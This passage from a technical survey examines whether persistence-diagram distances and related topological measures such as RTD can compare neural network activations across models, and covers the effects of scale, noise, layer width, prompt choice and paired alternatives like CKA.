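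One of his experiments tests whether the distance recognises related models. He compared a ResNet-50 with random weights, one pre-trained on the ImageNet photographs, and the same pre-trained network after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. He then plotted the bottleneck distances between all their diagrams using UMAP, which draws a flat map that keeps close neighbours together. In the first stage, the pre-trained and fine-tuned networks formed one cluster and the random network another, as one would hope. In later stages, the pre-trained and fine-tuned networks moved apart. The vision transformer showed much the same pattern.

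But the groupings were not always sensible. In the last stage of ResNet-50, the $H_0$ diagrams of the pre-trained network lay near those of the random one, while those of the fine-tuned network lay apart from both. In block 7 of the transformer, the $H_2$ diagrams of the fine-tuned and random networks formed a single cluster, although the two kinds stayed separate within it. The score is hard to use for matching, at least in those layers, because it places trained networks next to untrained ones.

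The bottleneck distance also reflected the order of layers poorly. In the transformer, block 1 was almost exactly as far from block 11 as block 8 was. Świder interprets this as evidence that each block transforms the topology differently. A simpler possible explanation is that block 11 has one long bar with no counterpart in earlier blocks, so its distance from all of them is half the length of that bar. This would also explain why the $H_2$ distances in the transformer depended almost entirely on the later of the two layers.

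### Four language models during fine-tuning

Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini-3.8B and Mistral-7B, each on three sets of human-approved answers: helpful ones, harmless ones and a mixture. They saved checkpoints as often as every five steps at the beginning. At each checkpoint they ran the same 750 prompts, of which 250 were helpful, 250 harmful and 250 benign. They made a separate point cloud for each kind of prompt in each of the five layers.

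Their main measurement is the 2-Wasserstein distance $v_t$ between the $H_1$ diagrams of successive checkpoints. The share of all movement that falls in the first third of training is

$$C = \frac{\sum_{t \le T/3} v_t}{\sum_t v_t}$$

To find out what $C$ would be by chance, they shuffled the order of the checkpoints 2,000 times and recomputed all the distances each time. The real $C$ was significantly higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data. The exception was Gemma trained on helpful answers, with $p = 0.12$. The same rise and fall appeared when they repeated the early part of training from three seeds in three of the models.

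This null is easy to beat. Shuffling puts early checkpoints next to late ones, so large jumps can land anywhere in the sequence. Any model that changes quickly at first and slowly later will pass, whatever one measures. The geometric controls (the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between its points) also showed the early burst, so detecting it does not require topology.

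The centre and variance in Gemma then settled by about step 35, but the $H_1$ distance stayed high. Malhotra and colleagues infer that persistent homology detects a continuing reorganisation that the simpler measures miss. They may be right, but the distance may also be summing small fluctuations in many short bars as training continues to shift the activations slightly. In another control, a random Gaussian cloud with the same number of points and dimensions had about 238 $H_1$ bars, none of them meaningful.

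The Gaussian control is a bigger problem for persistence entropy, a popular summary that measures how evenly the total bar length is spread over the bars. Its maximum is the logarithm of the number of bars. Each subsample had 160 prompts and therefore 159 finite $H_0$ bars, so the maximum was $\log 159 \approx 5.07$. The Gaussian clouds scored about 5.07, and the fine-tuned models came close. Random points in many dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart (about 90.5, give or take 1, in 4,096 dimensions with unit variance), so their bars have nearly equal lengths. Two unrelated models could therefore have very similar $H_0$ entropies only because the experimenter used the same number of prompts for both.

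At the end of training, a few $H_1$ features differed clearly between models trained on the three sets of answers, but with only one run per set, this could have been an effect of the seed. A permutation test cannot help here, because swapping the labels of three runs leaves the total separation between them unchanged. The test becomes possible with three seeds per set, and Malhotra and colleagues ran it this way on the early phase. The separation was no greater than expected by chance in TinyLlama, Gemma or Mistral, with $p$ between 0.92 and 0.998.

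They also warn against treating overlapping subsamples as independent observations. They drew 64 subsamples of 160 prompts from each set of 250, so two subsamples from the same set share about 102 prompts on average. Treating them as independent greatly inflated the significance of the results. Anyone who puts error bars on a diagram distance by resampling the inputs faces the same problem.

Malhotra and colleagues compared models only by when the distances peaked. They rescaled the distances separately for each model, because the size of the distances depends on the scale of the model's activations. They also standardised the other features within each model and say that the resulting separation values are not comparable across models. The study supports using diagram distances to follow one model over time, but it does not test whether they can match TinyLlama's layers to Mistral's.

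### Comparisons between model families

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compute bottleneck or Wasserstein distances between the activation clouds of different model families. Recent papers often include several families, but they compare each model only with itself. In *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)*, Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2026) removed one security log at a time from a language model's prompt and measured how much the diagram of its response changed. The log whose removal caused the largest change was identified as the source of the answer, with an average accuracy of over 97 per cent across four models. This is good evidence that diagram distances contain information about activations, but the method only ranks logs within one model, so the scale of the activations makes no difference to the ranking.

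*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) compares the diagrams of short-horizon and long-horizon prompts at each depth of several models. It also reports the Wasserstein distance divided by the bottleneck distance, a ratio near 1 when a single bar accounts for the difference. This ratio has no unit, so it is easier to compare between models than either distance, although it can grow with the number of bars. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-IV* (2026) computes both distances between successive layers, and *TopoQuant* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights of four model families with those of their compressed copies. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* compares five domains of concepts within each model. The domains contain different words, so a paired measure such as CKA cannot be used. The baseline is random nouns in matching numbers.

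*From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test across model families, covering 27 text-embedding models and 11 document collections. Rottach and colleagues described each cloud by a list of numbers, including statistics of its persistence diagram, its intrinsic dimension and how evenly it fills the space. They compared two models by adding up the differences between their lists. The models clustered by family and did not become more alike as they grew larger.

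That result is encouraging for identifying a model's family, but it is weak evidence about diagram distances. Only four of the 15 kinds of descriptor come from homology, and the other 11 might produce the same clusters alone. Members of a family can also share much more than a design. Three of the 27 models, for instance, are fine-tuned versions of the same Mistral model. Rottach and colleagues also divided each descriptor by its largest value in the whole collection, so adding one unusual model could change the score of every other pair.

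Diagram distances may also be less reliable across model families. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language and vision models agree fairly well on which inputs the minimum spanning tree joins, but much less on the lengths of its edges, which are all that an $H_0$ diagram keeps.

A proper test would need both a seed baseline and a null. The seed baseline requires training each architecture several times, as Purvine and colleagues did, to see whether two architectures differ more than two runs of the same architecture do. This is practical for small vision networks, but developers of large language models rarely release versions trained from more than one seed.

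Shuffling each neuron's activations separately across inputs gives a null for the score, whereas shuffling whole inputs leaves the diagram unchanged. The separate shuffle breaks the correlations between neurons but keeps each neuron's values, so the average squared distance between inputs stays exactly the same. If model A is no closer to model B than to a shuffled copy of B, the score gives no evidence of shared structure beyond scale. This is a weak test, since two unrelated models may pass it just because both have clusters. Networks trained on unrelated tasks would make a harder control.

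*Persistent Convolution* (Ashoff and Rodu, 2026) proposes a formal alternative, a permutation test on persistence landscapes and silhouettes that works for embeddings with any number of dimensions. It tests whether two embeddings have the same topological summary, but embeddings from different models almost never do. With enough inputs, the test can reject even a very close match, so its $p$-value cannot serve as a similarity score.

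## What goes wrong when two models share no geometric space?

Two models can lack a common space in three ways. If their neurons do not correspond, they have no common coordinates. If a distance of 1 means something different in each model, they have no common metric. If their activations come from different prompts, they have no common distribution. Missing coordinates pose little problem for persistence diagrams, but changing the metric or the prompts can alter a score completely even when both models stay the same.

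The lack of shared coordinates is harmless because the persistence diagram of a point cloud depends only on the distances between its points. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that a similarity score should ignore rotations, because they largely don't affect training by gradient descent. They also want the score to stay the same when the whole cloud is multiplied by a constant, but a raw diagram distance changes.

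### A network's function does not fix its distances

Suppose a layer produces the vector $h$ and the next layer multiplies it by the weight matrix $W$. For any invertible matrix $D$, replacing $h$ by $Dh$ and $W$ by $WD^{-1}$ leaves the result unchanged:

$$(WD^{-1})(Dh) = Wh$$

But $D$ can stretch the cloud of activations by different amounts in different directions. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) inserted such a map before the last layer of two trained image classifiers and adjusted the weights to compensate, which left all predictions unchanged. In a small network for handwritten digits, the cosine similarity between two inputs changed by 0.13 on average. In both this network and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, one or two of the ten nearest neighbours changed for a typical input.

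A circle shows what this can do to a diagram. Suppose two neurons place the inputs all the way around a circle of radius 1. Its loop is born at 0 and dies at √3 (about 1.73), the side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits inside. Now divide the second neuron's incoming weights and bias by some number and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. The circle becomes an ellipse that still reaches 1 in one direction but only $b$ in the other. Adamaszek, Adams and Reddy (2017), in *On Vietoris-Rips complexes of ellipses*, proved that for $b$ between 0.71 and 1 the loop dies at

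$$\frac{4\sqrt{3}\,b^2}{1+3b^2}$$

At $b = 0.71$, this value is 1.39. The ellipse also has a short bar in $H_2$, from 1.39 to 1.40, as if it enclosed a hollow space, although it is a flat curve.

The formula does not cover thinner ellipses, but the stability theorem limits how long their loop can last. Flattening the ellipse onto its long axis changes each distance by at most $2b$, and a line segment has no loops, so the loop lasts at most $4b$, or 0.04 when $b = 0.01$. The next layer multiplies the second neuron by 100 and recovers the circle exactly, so the two networks compute the same function even though one has a prominent loop and the other has almost none.

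Some networks have less freedom. A ReLU layer can rescale individual neurons, as in the example (with the circle shifted so that all activations are positive), but cannot mix them arbitrarily. GPT-2 and Llama rescale each vector to a standard length before passing it to a layer. Later weights can therefore undo a stretch of the standardised vectors, but not in general a stretch of the original ones.

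Kornblith and colleagues also point out that stretching the activations changes what a network learns, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. When they trained the same architecture from different seeds, the largest principal components came out similar, and so did the distances between inputs. They see this as a reason to keep distances in a similarity score. Cain draws the opposite conclusion and recommends either quantities that no invertible map can change or an explicit choice of standard coordinates. Kornblith and colleagues have the stronger argument for two seeds of one architecture. Models with different designs and training methods are less likely to arrive at the same metric, so the objection to comparing distances is harder to dismiss for them.

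### The prompts are part of the diagram

A layer's point cloud consists of its activations on a chosen set of inputs, so the diagram distance between two models depends on those inputs. If half of the prompts are in English and half in Finnish, any model that separates the two languages has one long bar in $H_0$. Removing the Finnish prompts removes the bar, even though the model hasn't changed. Two models can therefore have similar diagrams on the mixed set because both separate the languages, but different diagrams on the English prompts alone.

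Theorems that infer a shape from a sample assume much more than experimenters usually have. Adamaszek and colleagues list the main assumptions, which are that the sample comes from, or lies close to, one fixed shape, and that it is dense enough to leave no part of the shape far from a sampled point. Even then, most of these theorems recover the shape's holes only at thresholds below a limit that depends on the unknown shape. The stability theorem applies at every threshold, but as samples get denser, their diagrams approach one that can contain features the shape lacks, such as the hollow space in the ellipse's diagram.

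People write prompts for a purpose, so prompts are not a random sample from a fixed shape, and two collections of them may trace out different shapes within the same layer. Athreya and Rosen checked their results by repeating the analysis with ten different samples of inputs. This measures the variation between samples from one source, but not the effect of changing the source.

Sampling a high-dimensional shape densely is also impractical. If $n$ inputs are spread evenly over a shape with $m$ dimensions, the typical distance from an input to its nearest neighbour is proportional to $n^{-1/m}$. With 20 dimensions, halving this distance takes $2^{20}$ times as many inputs, so an experimenter with 250 prompts would need about 262 million.

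The number of prompts can change the distance between two models' persistence diagrams, because the $H_0$ bars shrink at different rates when the models' point clouds differ in dimension. Going from 250 to 2,500 prompts shortens the typical gap between neighbouring points by 21 per cent in a 10-dimensional cloud, but by only 11 per cent in a 20-dimensional one.

### Noise in many dimensions

High-dimensional noise causes trouble even when the models share a unit and a set of prompts. Suppose two points would be at distance $\delta$ without noise, and each of their $d$ coordinates receives independent Gaussian noise with variance $\nu$. The expected square of their distance is then

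$$\delta^2 + 2\nu d$$

and its variance is $8\nu^2 d + 8\nu\delta^2$. The term $2\nu d$ adds the same amount to every squared distance. On its own it would leave the order of the edges unchanged, so every loop would survive, with later birth and death thresholds. The random fluctuations do the real damage, because they let some edges across a loop enter too early and fill it in.

Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens as $d$ tends to infinity while the number of points and the number of dimensions their structure occupies stay fixed. They measure scale by ball radius, so the figures here are twice theirs. All finite $H_0$ bars end up near length $\sqrt{2\nu d}$. The bottleneck distance between the original and noisy $H_0$ diagrams is $\sqrt{2\nu d}/2$ plus a bounded error, so it grows without limit.

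For loops, the bottleneck distance stays bounded even though the noisy cloud's loops do not match the original ones. The noisy loops are born and die near $\sqrt{2\nu d}$, far from any original loop, but they are so short-lived that leaving them unmatched adds little to the distance. The original loops go unmatched too. Hiraoka and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the points of the two diagrams without using the diagonal, and that distance is unbounded. They conclude that the noisy diagram is unreliable in both homology dimensions.

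Noise that is small in each coordinate can add up in high dimensions. One simulation sampled 500 points from a square with sides of length 2 and added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.003 to each coordinate. In 10,000 dimensions, this noise alone would move two identical points about 0.45 apart.

Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, measured when a loop disappears. They placed 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1 and scored each diagram by the relative gap between its two longest loops,

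$$s = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the lengths of the two bars. If the circle's loop stands out clearly, $s$ is close to 1. With a noise level of 0.25 per coordinate, Euclidean distances no longer revealed a loop from about 30 dimensions onwards. The cause also changed with the dimension. In the plane, stray points land in the middle of the circle and fill the loop early, whereas in 50 dimensions the middle is empty but all distances have become too similar.

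In 50 dimensions, the noise adds an average of 6.25 to each squared distance. If it added exactly that amount every time, the circle's loop would still last from 2.50 to 3.04. But the squared distances that should close the loop average around 6.25 with a standard deviation of 1.25, and those that should fill it average around 9.25 with a standard deviation of 1.75. The two groups overlap, and with half a million pairs of points, many edges are added in the wrong order.

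Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *How high is 'high'?*, reached a more hopeful result from a different assumption. They model each neuron as a random function of a hidden variable, such as position on a circle, plus noise, so a wider layer contains more signal as well as more noise. After they divide all vectors by the square root of the width, the noise again adds a constant to every squared distance, but the fluctuations shrink as the layer gets wider. Apart from the effect of this constant, the diagram approaches that of the hidden shape if the effective number of independent neurons is much larger than the logarithm of the number of inputs. For 250 inputs, that logarithm is only 5.5. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs, a circle emerged as the number of neurons rose from 3 to 20.

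The two results are consistent because width hurts if the structure has a fixed size while noise accumulates, and helps if the structure grows with the layer. "Noise" here means variation between inputs that is unrelated to the shape of interest, such as the exact wording of a prompt, since a trained network adds no random noise when it processes a prompt. How much of this variation a layer contains has to be measured.

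### Two models made of noise

The effect of width on the score is easiest to see in two models with no structure. Suppose a layer in one model has 768 neurons, a layer in the other has 4,096, and every activation is independent noise with variance 1. Two inputs are typically √(2 × 768) = 39.2 apart in the narrow layer and √(2 × 4,096) = 90.5 apart in the wide one, give or take about 1 in both cases.

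With 250 inputs per model, the 249 finite $H_0$ deaths lie near 39.2 in one diagram and 90.5 in the other, or slightly lower, because the minimum spanning tree uses the shortest edges. Matching a bar in one diagram to a bar in the other gives a distance of 51.3. Leaving both unmatched gives 19.6 for the short bar and 45.3 for the long one. The bottleneck distance uses only the larger of these, so it is about 45.3. $W_1$ adds them to get 64.9, which is more than 51.3, so it matches the bars instead and totals about 249 × 51.3, or 12,800.

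Both numbers reflect width alone. Two noise models of the same width would get a score close to zero, and so would two structured models of the same width if enough noise covered their structure. On such data, a raw diagram distance would sort models by width.

### How many dimensions do activations use?

Noise that is equally strong in every direction is the worst case, and the activations of language models look quite different. A common measure of how evenly a cloud spreads over its directions is the participation ratio, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) defines as

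$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. It equals the width if all directions have the same variance, and 1 if the cloud lies on a line.

The participation ratio (PR) determines how similar the distances between points are. In a Gaussian cloud, the standard deviation of the squared distances is $\sqrt{2/PR}$ times their mean. This is 2 per cent of the mean for isotropic noise in 4,096 dimensions, and 32 per cent for any cloud with a participation ratio of 20, however many dimensions it has. The scale of the distances depends on the total variance, not on the participation ratio.

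*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports that, across its 18 models, the participation ratio of two selected subspaces of the activations did not rise with model width. This is evidence against the worst case, but only for the parts of the activations in those subspaces.

Local measurements agree. A widely used estimator called TwoNN takes the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a space with many dimensions these are almost equal. If the density is roughly uniform nearby, the dimension can be estimated from $n$ points as

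$$\hat{m} = \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln\left(r_2(i)/r_1(i)\right)}$$

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of layers in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. In each model, the highest estimate for any layer was between 19 and 22, or 1 to 3 per cent of the width.

Depth matters more than width here. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, the local dimension fell with depth in most models, while the participation ratio fell at first and then rose. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) found middle layers to be lower-dimensional than those near the output. It also found that layers with a lower dimension tended to keep the closest inputs further apart, with a rank correlation of −0.79. A score comparing a middle layer of one model with a late layer of another would therefore partly reflect their difference in depth.

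*Time in the Residual Stream* also reports that the participation ratio differed by at most 0.03 between short-horizon and long-horizon prompts, although the local neighbourhoods shifted. A single number that summarises a cloud's overall spectrum can therefore miss an effect of the prompts that a persistence diagram might capture.

A low participation ratio can be a bad sign, because a few directions may account for most of the variance. Suppose a layer has 768 independent neurons, of which 767 have variance 1 and one has variance 1,000. The participation ratio drops from 768 to about 3. Sansford and colleagues define the effective number of neurons as the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. Here it is only 1.8, so their guarantee no longer applies. Most of the difference between two inputs comes from a single neuron, and the diagram reflects little of the other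 767. The middle layers of language models are also where *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* found the activations most concentrated in a few directions.

### What rescaling can and cannot repair

The table shows how common remedies affect the noise example.

| Treatment | Typical distance, width 768 | Typical distance, width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 90.5 |
| Divide by the square root of the width | 1.41 | 1.41 |
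| Divide by the median distance | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine distance | 1 | 1 |
| Standardise each neuron | 39.2 | 90.5 |
| Normalised PCA with 10 components | 4.5 | 4.5 |

For pure noise, dividing by the square root of the width almost completely solves the problem, reducing the bottleneck distance from 45.3 to roughly 0.1. The remaining distance comes from the fluctuations, which are relatively larger in the narrow layer.

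Rescaling cannot reveal a circle that noise has hidden among other short loops, because multiplying all distances by a constant multiplies $p_1$ and $p_2$ by the same constant and leaves the score $s$ of Damrich and colleagues unchanged. For a circle of fixed size, the fluctuations in squared distance eventually grow with the square root of the number of neurons, so the radius needed to stand out grows with the fourth root of that number. Going from 768 to 4,096 neurons raises that radius by about half.

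Dividing by a quantile of the distances, such as the median, works for real activations too, because it corrects for the total variance as well as the width. Kornblith and colleagues similarly use the median distance to set the scale of one version of CKA. However, dividing removes information about absolute size. If a layer has collapsed all inputs to nearly one point, division enlarges the tiny remaining differences and makes them look like ordinary structure.

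The median can also jump when the prompts change slightly. Suppose 250 prompts form two tight clusters, with distances of about 1 within a cluster and 10 between them. If each cluster has 125 prompts, just over half of all pairs span the two clusters, so the median is 10. If the clusters have 140 and 110 prompts, just under half of the pairs do, and the median is 1. Moving 15 prompts from one topic to the other would therefore make every bar ten times as long. A higher quantile avoids this case, but the 90 per cent quantile has the same problem when the smaller cluster contains about 13 of the 250 prompts.

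### Cosine distance and standardised neurons

Cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, ignores their lengths. This removes differences in scale, but also any information in the lengths. Cosine distance also depends on where the origin is. If all activations share a large common component, all angles are small and all bars are short, so it makes sense to subtract the average vector first. Cain's experiments show that cosine distance does not solve the problem of linear maps either.

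Nor does it remove noise. Sansford and colleagues show that independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $p$ neurons shrinks the cosine between two signal vectors of length $R$ by the factor

$$\frac{R^2}{R^2 + p\sigma^2}$$

With $R = 10$ and unit noise, cosines that ranged from −1 to 1 now range from −0.115 to 0.115 in a layer of 768 neurons, and from −0.024 to 0.024 in one of 4,096. Random fluctuations in the cosine are about 0.036 and 0.016, respectively. The signal is therefore about three times the noise in the narrow layer but only one and a half times the noise in the wide one.

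Standardising divides each neuron's activations by their standard deviation. This undoes the rescaling of single neurons, so it turns the thin ellipse in the earlier example back into a circle, but only if the ellipse's axes line up with the neurons' axes. If the long axis runs diagonally, both neurons have the same standard deviation and the ellipse stays just as thin. Standardised diagrams can therefore change when the coordinates are rotated, while unstandardised ones do not. Standardising also gives a nearly silent neuron as much weight as an informative one, and it doesn't correct for differences in layer width.

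### Normalised PCA

Normalised principal component analysis keeps the first $s$ principal components and rescales each to the same variance. This turns any thin ellipse into a circle, whichever way it points, and removes the effect of width. Hiraoka and colleagues proved that after this treatment the noisy diagram stays within a bounded distance of the original, however large $d$ becomes, even when distances to the diagonal don't count.

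The method bounds the error but does not recover the original shape. Hiraoka and colleagues' proof shows that the diagram of the treated data approaches the diagram of treated noise. In the limit, the expected squared distance between two inputs is $2s$, whatever their original distance. They acknowledge that the original geometry is lost in this setting and that the method reduces the problem without eliminating it.

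In experiments by Damrich and colleagues on 1,000 points in 50 dimensions, PCA found loops when it kept the right number of components. Keeping too few destroyed the loop, and keeping too many retained the noise. Rescaling the components did not consistently help. Nobody knows the right number for a layer of a language model, and two models may need different numbers.

Keeping every component is worse, because with 250 inputs in general position and at least 249 neurons, full normalisation puts every pair of inputs at the same distance, √498, or about 22.3. Every model then has the same 249 bars in $H_0$ and no loops, so every pair of models gets a perfect score. Kornblith and colleagues proved that every score unchanged by invertible linear maps has this weakness in layers that wide.

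### Distances on a neighbour graph

Damrich and colleagues recommend replacing Euclidean distances altogether. They connect each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours to form a graph. The effective resistance between two points is based on the average number of steps a random walker takes along the edges to get from one to the other and back. They correct it by removing the part that, in large graphs, reflects only how many neighbours each point has. Diffusion distance instead compares where walkers from the two points are likely to be after a fixed number of steps. A single wrong edge across a loop hardly affects either distance, because both depend on all paths.

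Effective resistance and diffusion distance still found the circle in 50 dimensions at a noise level of 0.25. At half that noise level, they worked in more than ten times as many dimensions as Euclidean distance before failing too. They also did best across six data sets of gene activity in single cells, where biologists knew how many loops to expect. But on a torus, effective resistance did no better than Euclidean distance, and diffusion distance did poorly, until a denser sample improved the results for these two distances.

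A neighbour graph is useful for comparing models because it has no unit. Multiplying all activations by 10 leaves the neighbours the same, and so does a change in width that preserves the order of the neighbours. Unlike rescaling, the graph can also recover a loop that Euclidean distances hide, but the diagram no longer shows how far apart the inputs were. A linear map can still change the neighbours, as Cain found. The values depend on $k$ and on the number of inputs, so both models need the same settings. The formulas also require a connected graph, which is a problem if the inputs form well-separated clusters. Damrich and colleagues suggest neural network activations as an application but did not test them.

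### Equal samples

Giving both models the same number of inputs ensures that their $H_0$ diagrams have the same number of bars. If one model has more inputs, the experimenter can repeatedly draw equal subsamples and average the scores, but smaller samples reduce resolution and weaker loops may disappear. On a circle of radius 1, a loop can form only once the distance threshold reaches the largest gap between neighbouring inputs. This gap averages about 0.15 with 250 random inputs and about 0.56 with 50, so the smaller sample shortens the loop's bar by about a quarter.

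Using equal numbers of prompts doesn't make different prompts comparable, and neither do the other remedies. If one model is run on legal questions and the other on recipes, rescaling cannot separate the difference between the models from the difference between the prompts. The only direct solution is to run both models on the same prompts, which is usually easy when the experimenter has access to both. Both diagrams then describe the same set of prompts, though the score still holds only for that set.

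## What is lost when the score ignores which input is which

Suppose two language models process the same six sentences. Sentences 1, 2 and 3 are in English and the others are in Finnish. Sentences 1, 4 and 5 are questions and the others are statements. Model A groups the sentences by language, as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Its representations of two sentences are 1 apart if the sentences are in the same group and 10 apart if they are in different groups. Model B has the same two distances within and between groups, but it groups the sentences into questions, {1, 4, 5}, and statements, {2, 3, 6}.

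Renumbering the sentences turns one cloud into the other, so the two models have identical diagrams. Both $H_0$ diagrams contain (0, 1) four times, (0, 10) once and (0, ∞) once, and neither cloud has a loop. Every distance between the diagrams is therefore 0, even though the models group the sentences by different properties. All ten ways to divide six sentences into two groups of three give this same diagram. There are more than $10^{73}$ ways to divide 250 sentences into two equal groups.

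Paired measures avoid the problem by comparing the models input by input. Klabunde and colleagues define a representational similarity measure as one that takes two tables of activations whose rows refer to the same inputs. Anyone who has run both models on the same inputs knows the pairing, so a diagram distance discards information they already have.

### Measures that use every pair of inputs

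CKA compares inner products. Let $K_{ij}$ be the inner product of the vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$ in one model, after subtracting the average vector, and let $L_{ij}$ be the same for the other model. In its simplest form,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

For the six sentences, the inner products are about 25 within a group and −25 between groups. The two models' inner products have the same sign in 20 of the 36 entries and opposite signs in the other 16, so CKA is roughly (20 − 16)/36 = 0.11. The exact value is 0.12.

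Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each model and correlates the two lists. Many users choose Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. For the six sentences, this correlation is −0.11. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) proposes a topological extension of RSA that replaces the distances with statistics that play down geometry, and tests it on simulated data and brain scans.

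CKA and RSA use all pairs of inputs. Most of the 31,125 pairs in a cloud of 250 inputs are far apart, so the broad arrangement of the cloud largely determines their scores. Paired topological measures depend mainly on the 249 edges of the minimum spanning tree.

### Representation Topology Divergence

*Representation Topology Divergence* (Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known paired topological measure, RTD. It compares model A with a mixture of A and B. Let $w$ and $\tilde w$ be the tables of distances between inputs in A and B, each divided by its 0.9-quantile to give them a common scale. The mixture gives each pair of inputs the shorter of its two distances, $\min(w, \tilde w)$, so an edge enters the mixture as soon as it enters either model. If two clusters are close together in B but far apart in A, they merge later in A than in the mixture, and RTD adds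 up these delays.

To find the delays, one computes the persistence diagram of a larger table with two copies of every input and one extra point, $O$:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} w & (w^+)^{\top} & 0 \\ w^+ & \min(w,\tilde w) & \infty \\ 0 & \infty & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Distances among the first copies are A's, and distances among the second copies are the mixture's. Distances between first and second copies come from the table $w^+$, which is $w$ with its upper triangle replaced by infinity, so the two copies of an input are at distance 0. The point $O$ is at distance 0 from all first copies and infinitely far from the second copies. Adding $O$ cancels every feature that the mixture shares with A.

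In the example, both 0.9-quantiles are 10, so scaling would only divide the RTD scores by 10, and the scores here are unscaled. At threshold 1, a loop runs from sentence 1 to $O$, then to sentence 4, and back to sentence 1 through the mixture, where B's short distance joins sentences 4 and 1. Nothing fills this loop until threshold 10, when A's two groups also merge. The difference in clustering therefore appears as a loop with the bar (1, 10).

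RTD also counts disagreements about loops. Sentences 1, 2, 6 and 4 form a loop in the mixture because 1–2 and 6–4 are close in A, while 2–6 and 4–1 are close in B. This loop also lasts from 1 to 10, so the RTD from A to B is 9 + 9 = 18.

Barannikov and colleagues proved that if RTD is zero, the two models have the same diagrams and their features lie in the same places. The six sentences show that identical diagrams do not guarantee a zero RTD. RTD's bars come from a table that mixes the two models' distances, so RTD is not a distance between the models' diagrams. Building that table requires knowing which input is which.

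### Subtracting spanning trees

Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, kept only the part of RTD that concerns clusters. If $\mathrm{MST}(w)$ is the total length of the minimum spanning tree for the distances $w$, then

$$\mathrm{RTD\text{-}lite}(w,\tilde w) = \mathrm{MST}(w) - \mathrm{MST}(\min(w,\tilde w))$$

A's tree has four edges of length 1 and one of length 10, which add up to 14. In the mixture, edges of length 1 connect all six sentences, so its tree has length 5. RTD-lite is 14 − 5 = 9, the same as the cluster part of RTD.

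The subtraction works because the length of a spanning tree is a count of components added up over all thresholds. If $\kappa_w(t)$ is the number of components at threshold $t$, then

$$\mathrm{RTD\text{-}lite}(w,\tilde w) = \int_0^\infty \bigl(\kappa_w(t) - \kappa_{\min(w,\tilde w)}(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

Between thresholds 1 and 10, A has two components and the mixture has one, which gives a difference of 9. A slower algorithm also lists the bars, one for each edge of the mixture's tree. Each bar starts when its edge merges two clusters in the mixture and ends when A connects an input in one cluster to an input in the other. Tulchinskii and colleagues proved that each edge of A's tree ends exactly one bar, so the bar lengths add up to the difference between the trees' total edge lengths.

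RTD-lite is still closely related to a diagram distance. All $H_0$ bars start at 0, so if one adds the changes in birth and death, as Skraba and Turner do for $p = 1$, RTD-lite equals $W_1$ between A's $H_0$ diagram and the mixture's. An ordinary diagram distance would use B's own diagram instead of the mixture's.

The result depends on which model comes first. Exchanging A and B changes RTD-lite by $\mathrm{MST}(w) - \mathrm{MST}(\tilde w)$, the difference in total bar length between the two models, so users average the two directions. Wang and Hu remove the asymmetry with Symmetric Representation Topology Divergence (SRTD), which compares the mixture with a second mixture made from the longer of each pair's two distances. The version based on spanning trees is

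$$\mathrm{SRTD\text{-}lite} = \mathrm{MST}(\max(w,\tilde w)) - \mathrm{MST}(\min(w,\tilde w))$$

Only the pairs 2–3 and 4–5 are close in both models. The tree for the longer distances therefore has two edges of length 1 and three of length 10, and SRTD-lite is 32 − 5 = 27. Another variant, Max-RTD-lite, subtracts A's tree from the tree for the longer distances, which gives 32 − 14 = 18 here. SRTD-lite is always the sum of RTD-lite and Max-RTD-lite. Half of SRTD-lite, 13.5 here, therefore lies between the other two scores, although Wang and Hu state this of SRTD-lite itself.

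### Comparing the order in which clusters merge

Besides the asymmetry, Wang and Hu object that these divergences have no upper limit and grow with the number of inputs, $n$. In a cloud with $m$ dimensions, the length of the spanning tree grows roughly as $n^{1-1/m}$. With 20 dimensions, going from 500 to 5,000 inputs makes a tree about nine times as long, and RTD-lite grows just as fast if both of its trees do. Dividing by the number of bars would remove most of this growth, so the dependence on sample size is easier to fix than the lack of an upper limit.

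One solution, Normalized Topological Similarity (NTS), uses ranks instead of lengths. It takes all pairs of inputs that form an edge in either model's spanning tree and computes Spearman's correlation between the two models' values for those pairs. In NTS-E, the value is the distance between the two inputs, while in NTS-M it is the threshold at which they first belong to the same component, which is the length of the longest edge on the path between them in the spanning tree.

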